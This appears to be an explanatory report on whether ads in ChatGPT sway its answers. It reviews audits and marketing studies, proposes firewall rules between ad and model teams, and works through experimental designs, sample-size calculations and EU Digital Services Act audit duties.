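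Newspapers also had rivals, which could report a car recall that one paper had ignored. A disagreement between two AI assistants on the same question is only weak evidence of advertising influence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's recommendations differed from those in AI Overviews about as much as from its own earlier ones. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini had no source website in common in 76.7% of comparisons. Comparing trends across assistants is more useful. If assistants with ads brought up mattresses more often each year and assistants without ads did not, outsiders would have reason to ask the companies selling ads for an explanation.

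### Keeping the model ignorant of the advertisers

The publisher of the Los Angeles Times thought journalists would stay independent if they didn't know about the arena deal. An AI company can apply that idea much more strictly, because reporters see the ads in their own newspaper, while a model can get information about current advertisers only from training, the system prompt or the conversation.

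The company should therefore keep everything in the ad stack away from the answering model. In ChatGPT, this includes "context hints", in which advertisers describe what they sell, who might want it and when. Zhang and colleagues tested such hints on ad-ranking systems they built, and found that the hints moved an ad up by about 0.6 to 1.2 places on average. This gives advertisers good reason to write persuasive hints, which might also influence the answers of a model that read them.

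If the company keeps ads out of the conversation, the model won't know which mattress a user means by "Is the mattress in that ad any good?" The company could give the model the ad only when a user asks about it, and log each time this happens.

A company can never keep all information about its advertisers out of its model. Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* names Expedia, Ford, Target and Adobe among ChatGPT's first advertisers, and a future model may well have such articles in its training data. That should do no harm unless the company also rewards the model for favouring those advertisers. Withholding this information also can't prevent a general drift towards shopping, because a model can suggest mattresses to people with back pain without any data on who sells them. The journalists in Los Angeles did not know about the profit-sharing,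 and they still filled a magazine with friendly articles about the arena.

Another advantage of software is that a company can rerun it many times with one thing changed, which isn't possible with a human critic. Zhang and colleagues made about 1.19 million such comparisons, ranking the same ads for the same question with and without a hint. A company could similarly compare every new version's answers with the ad system on and off.

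### Rules that leave a record

A promise to keep revenue out of answers is easier to check if each rule produces a document. The following rules would cover most of the routes by which advertising could change an answer:

| Rule | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward ad revenue, ad clicks, purchases or openings for ads | A dated list of every reward signal and source of training data |
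| Nobody considers those figures when choosing which version to launch | The measurements that the decision-makers had, saved before the launch |
| The answering model gets nothing from the ad stack unless a user asks about an ad | The complete input to the model in a random sample of test conversations |
| Ad staff send requests to model staff only through a logged channel | The log, including requests that the model staff refused |
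| Staff can object without being punished | Their objections, the replies, and the objectors' later pay and promotions |
| The company compares each new version with one at least a year old | The results, including how often each version mentions products |
| An outside auditor can examine all of this every year | The auditor's full report |

The rule about launches would probably cost the most. Suppose a new version gives better advice but names fewer products, and advertising income falls by 10%. At ChatGPT's August rate, that is a loss of $100 million a year. Managers would reasonably object that they need to know about such a loss to run the business. Under the rule, they could learn about it only after the model team had judged the new version on quality and recorded its decision. If the managers then delayed the launch to protect revenue, they would have to tell the outside reviewer,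 which would prevent them from presenting a commercial decision as a technical one.

A ban on revenue figures would also fail if it allowed figures that rise and fall with revenue, such as the share of conversations about shopping. But the model team may have good reasons to count products, such as checking that the assistant recommends ones that exist. No list of forbidden measurements can settle every case, so the auditor would also need to know who asked for a measurement and why.

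People who know that an auditor will read the log may write bland requests and discuss their real reasons in person. The evidence about Google's code yellow is good because the executives wrote frankly to one another and did not expect a court to publish their emails. A log would still help, because it is hard to change a model used by a billion people without giving somebody written instructions.

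The company would also need a rule for changing the firewall. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to "evolve our advertising program" with new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads, which Battelle considered a very large loophole. A company could promise several months' notice before weakening any rule and keep the earlier wording online.

### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

Outsiders who can't see internal records can study only what appears on the screen. The largest academic study so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August 2026. It is a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run simulated accounts and record what a service shows each one.

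According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes, races and ethnicities. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product.

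Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 lowers the odds by almost two-thirds (0.98^50 is about 0.36). The researchers found no clear link with race, but thought their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers might have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated users might have had different conversations.

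The study measured who sees ads, not whether ads change answers. A match between an ad and an answer doesn't show that the ad influenced the answer. In one of the study's examples, someone asked how to build muscle, and ChatGPT talked about eating protein and showed an ad for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. Protein is ordinary advice for building muscle, and the ad system is designed to choose ads that suit the conversation, so the ad and the answer would match even with a perfect firewall.

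### How often answers mention the advertiser

SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking companies' visibility in search engines and AI answers, compared ChatGPT's ads with the answers above them. On 23 July, it ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States, and an ad appeared under 12,974 of the answers (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). It had earlier run the same prompts in Google's AI Mode.

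| | ChatGPT | Google AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that brought up an ad | 25.94% | 29.45% |
| Ads whose advertiser's website was among the answer's sources | 3.63% | 11.53% |
| Ads whose exact web page was among the sources | 0.09% | 1.95% |

ChatGPT's answers named the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of cases. Two other companies with something to sell have reported similar findings. Floodlight, which sells advertising services, ran 550 shopping queries and found that the brand ChatGPT recommended was almost never the one advertising, according to the Star-Telegram. Adblock Plus' *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026), from the makers of an ad blocker, reports that the answer sometimes recommends a competitor of the sponsor.

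These results suggest that companies can't simply buy a recommendation along with their ad. If they could, advertisers would presumably appear in far more than one answer in twenty. But the low overlap does not prove that the answers are independent of advertising, because nobody knows what the overlap would have been without it. If ChatGPT would have mentioned these brands in 3% of the same answers had they never advertised, the observed 4.44% would mean that advertising had raised their mentions by almost half. If it would have mentioned them in 6%, the same result would mean that they were mentioned less often than they would have been without advertising.

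There are innocent reasons to expect few answers to mention the advertiser. A company gains more from an ad when the answer above leaves it out, so companies may aim their ads at those conversations. Some ads are also unrelated to the question. Deda reports that 14.35% of ads matched their prompt no better than a randomly chosen ad would, such as one for an electricity supplier under a question about a newspaper subscription. But excluding these ads would raise the share of answers that mention the advertiser to about 5% at most, so they explain little of the low figure.

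Google's higher figure is not evidence that it sells citations either, because its AI answers may cite more of the websites that buy ads. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that retailers and manufacturers made up about a third of the sources in AI Overviews, while more than half of ChatGPT's sources were news and review sites. They did not study AI Mode, but Google may choose sources for both products in similar ways.

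A count of advertisers' names would also miss some kinds of influence. An answer could help a mattress maker by mentioning a competitor's faults, or by suggesting a new mattress to someone who only needed to stretch. SE Ranking advises its customers that ads won't get them into ChatGPT's answers, so they should work on their visibility separately. The advice may be right, but SE Ranking has a commercial interest in giving it because it encourages customers to buy its software.

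### A before-and-after claim

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that sells tracking of brands' visibility in AI answers, has made the much more dramatic claim that OpenAI was secretly preparing ChatGPT for ads. Its *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* is based on 206,412 ChatGPT responses about 43 brands, from 14 November 2025 to 22 January 2026. The average number of citations per response jumped from 5.7 to 10.4 around 1 December. Seer also found more responses of types it associates with buying, and changes in how often ChatGPT mentioned the brands. It calls this evidence a "smoking gun".

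The jump in citations at the start of December was probably too large to be chance, but Seer has no good evidence that advertising caused it. Altman's "code red", which put improving ChatGPT ahead of advertising, came in the same month, and one might expect such an effort to increase citations. People were also shopping for Christmas, and websites were publishing gift guides for ChatGPT to find. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of changes that happen together, a problem statisticians call confounding.

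Seer's explanation also fits almost any result. The brands' visibility rose from 41.3% in November to 46.2% in December, then fell to 43.7% in early January. Seer attributes the rise to testing and the fall to creating scarcity so that companies would need to buy ads. It emphasises that 55.8% of the brands (24 of 43) lost visibility, but 43 coin tosses would produce at least 24 heads more than a quarter of the time. The average fall in visibility was larger than chance would easily explain, but the same confounding affects it.

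Seer's data end on 22 January, and ChatGPT showed its first ad on 9 February, so Seer could not have observed whether ChatGPT favoured companies that were advertising on it. The small *p*-values show that some of the changes were real, but they don't identify the cause. To identify it, Seer would have needed a comparison, such as asking the same questions of an assistant whose owner had no plans for ads.

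### Two better tests

The most direct test from outside would compare accounts with ads and accounts without them. Comparing free accounts with paid ones could mislead, because subscribers may get a better model, which would also change the answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reported at launch that free users could turn ads off, which allows a comparison within one plan. Where that option is available, researchers could create several hundred free accounts and turn off ads on a random half of them. They would ask the same questions at the same times from every account, staying well below the lower message limit that comes with turning ads off. The people counting the recommendations should not know which accounts had ads.

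The researchers would have to use ChatGPT as its users do. Sending questions through OpenAI's developer interface is much easier, but when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question both ways a fraction of a second apart, the two answers shared only 12% of their source websites on average. Their own test of ChatGPT would not work here either, because they used it without logging in, and OpenAI shows ads only to logged-in users.

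The other test would follow brands as they start to advertise. Suppose ChatGPT mentions a mattress brand in 20% of relevant answers before its first ad and in 24% afterwards. Over the same period, similar brands that never advertised go from 20% to 23%, perhaps because a new version of ChatGPT names more products. The estimated effect of advertising is then:

(24 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 1 percentage point

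This subtraction removes whatever affected all the brands equally, which Seer's comparison could not do, but it leaves in anything that affected only the advertiser. For example, a company often starts advertising when it launches a product, and reviews of the new product might also lead ChatGPT to mention the brand more.

Researchers could get around this by deciding at random who advertises. Any business can now buy ChatGPT ads, so a university could recruit 40 small companies, pay for 20 of them to advertise in the spring and let the others start in the autumn. SE Ranking's own trial suggests that this is practical, since its 48 ads appeared more than 97,000 times in about two weeks. It reported the clicks and sign-ups, but not whether ChatGPT began to mention SE Ranking more often. However, an AI company has little reason to please a small customer, so a firewall that holds in this experiment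 might still fail with a retailer that spends $50 million a year.

OpenAI introduced ads in stages, first in the United States, then in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and later in many more countries. Researchers who had recorded answers in all of these countries from the start could also check whether the answers changed as ads arrived in each one.

All these tests can miss effects that differ between users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X, each controlled by an AI agent with one of 14 invented personalities. Accounts with the same personality followed the same rules but displayed a different age, gender or location. On average, these details made almost no difference to the posts X showed, because their effects within particular personalities went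 in opposite directions and cancelled out. Ads in ChatGPT might similarly change the advice poorer users get without changing the average answer. Auditors could easily miss this without accounts like the ones Lurie and her colleagues used.

### How many answers a test needs

Because ChatGPT's recommendations vary so much, a fair test needs a lot of them. Suppose it mentions a brand in 20% of answers without ads, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 22%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real. The number of answers they need from each group is:

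*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.20 and *p*₂ is 0.22. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in square brackets measure how much the answers vary by chance:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The researchers therefore need about 6,500 answers with ads and 6,500 without. Smaller effects quickly become expensive to find, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers:

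| Rise in mentions | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 |

The before-and-after test needs even more answers, because chance affects four numbers instead of two. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 12,800 answers in each of the four groups, or about 51,000 in total.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers from the same account will resemble one another if ChatGPT draws on earlier chats. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per account and ρ is the correlation between them. If 100 accounts each supply 65 answers and the correlation is only 0.05, the 6,500 answers give about as much information as 1,550 independent ones. That is enough to detect a rise of about 4 points, but not 2. Using many accounts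 and many different questions is therefore better than repeating the same question on a few accounts.

Testing many brands separately also risks false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, a study of 100 brands would, on average, wrongly flag about five as benefiting from advertising even if none did. Researchers should decide in advance to measure the average effect across all the advertisers, and treat results for single brands as leads to follow up.

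A study of this size is feasible, since Lurie and her colleagues held more than 127,000 conversations. But running fake accounts is slow and can be legally risky. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes the constant human supervision the accounts needed and the effort it took to keep them from being banned. The audit covered four topics in one location for ten days. It also warns that platforms may treat new accounts differently from those with a long history. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that the legal risk arises because researchers often have to hide that their accounts are fake to get realistic results. An AI company that recognised the test accounts could also give them cleaner answers than it gives everyone else.

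### Drift that reaches everyone

Even a perfect test of this kind would compare one group of ChatGPT accounts or brands with another. If revenue has influenced the model itself, that influence would be present in both groups. Suppose that after two years of launch decisions ChatGPT suggests a new mattress to 30% of people with back pain, up from 20%. Accounts with ads, accounts without ads, and subscribers on the most expensive plan would all get that advice 30% of the time if they use the same model. The test would find no difference, and OpenAI could truthfully announce that an independent study had found no effect of ads on answers.

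The before-and-after test would miss it too, because the extra suggestions could help every mattress brand, whether or not it advertised. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as a shift from what the model would have produced without the intervention, but a model that has already drifted can't provide that baseline.

Outsiders could detect a change by comparing today's answers with archived ones, or ChatGPT's trend with an ad-free assistant's, but they could not tell what caused it. The newer model might suggest mattresses because better medical evidence had appeared, or because more websites were recommending them.

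Internal records could help an auditor work out whether advertising caused a change in the assistant's answers. The auditor could list every launch of the past two years, note which decisions took advertising figures into account, and put the same back-pain questions to the versions before and after each launch. If mattress suggestions rose mainly at the launches where those figures were considered, and hardly at the others, advertising would be the most likely cause. If they rose equally at both, the auditor should look for another explanation. To test a suspicious reward signal, the company could train two small models that differ only in that signal and compare their advice, which would cost far less than retraining ChatGPT.

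Such an auditor can find only what the company has kept. If the company deletes old models after a few months, or if managers discuss revenue without writing anything down, the comparison becomes guesswork. Rules for saving measurements and old models therefore have to be in place before anyone suspects a problem.

European Union law may soon require some of this access. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine at the end of August, which brings it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The act requires such services to publish an archive of their ads, which would give researchers the campaign dates they need.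 It also requires independent audits and access to some internal data for approved researchers.

The company pays for the audits, and they will cover its duties under the act, not its promise about answers. But those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that these include risks to people shopping online. An auditor could reasonably treat a drift towards advertisers as such a risk and ask how OpenAI chooses which model to launch.
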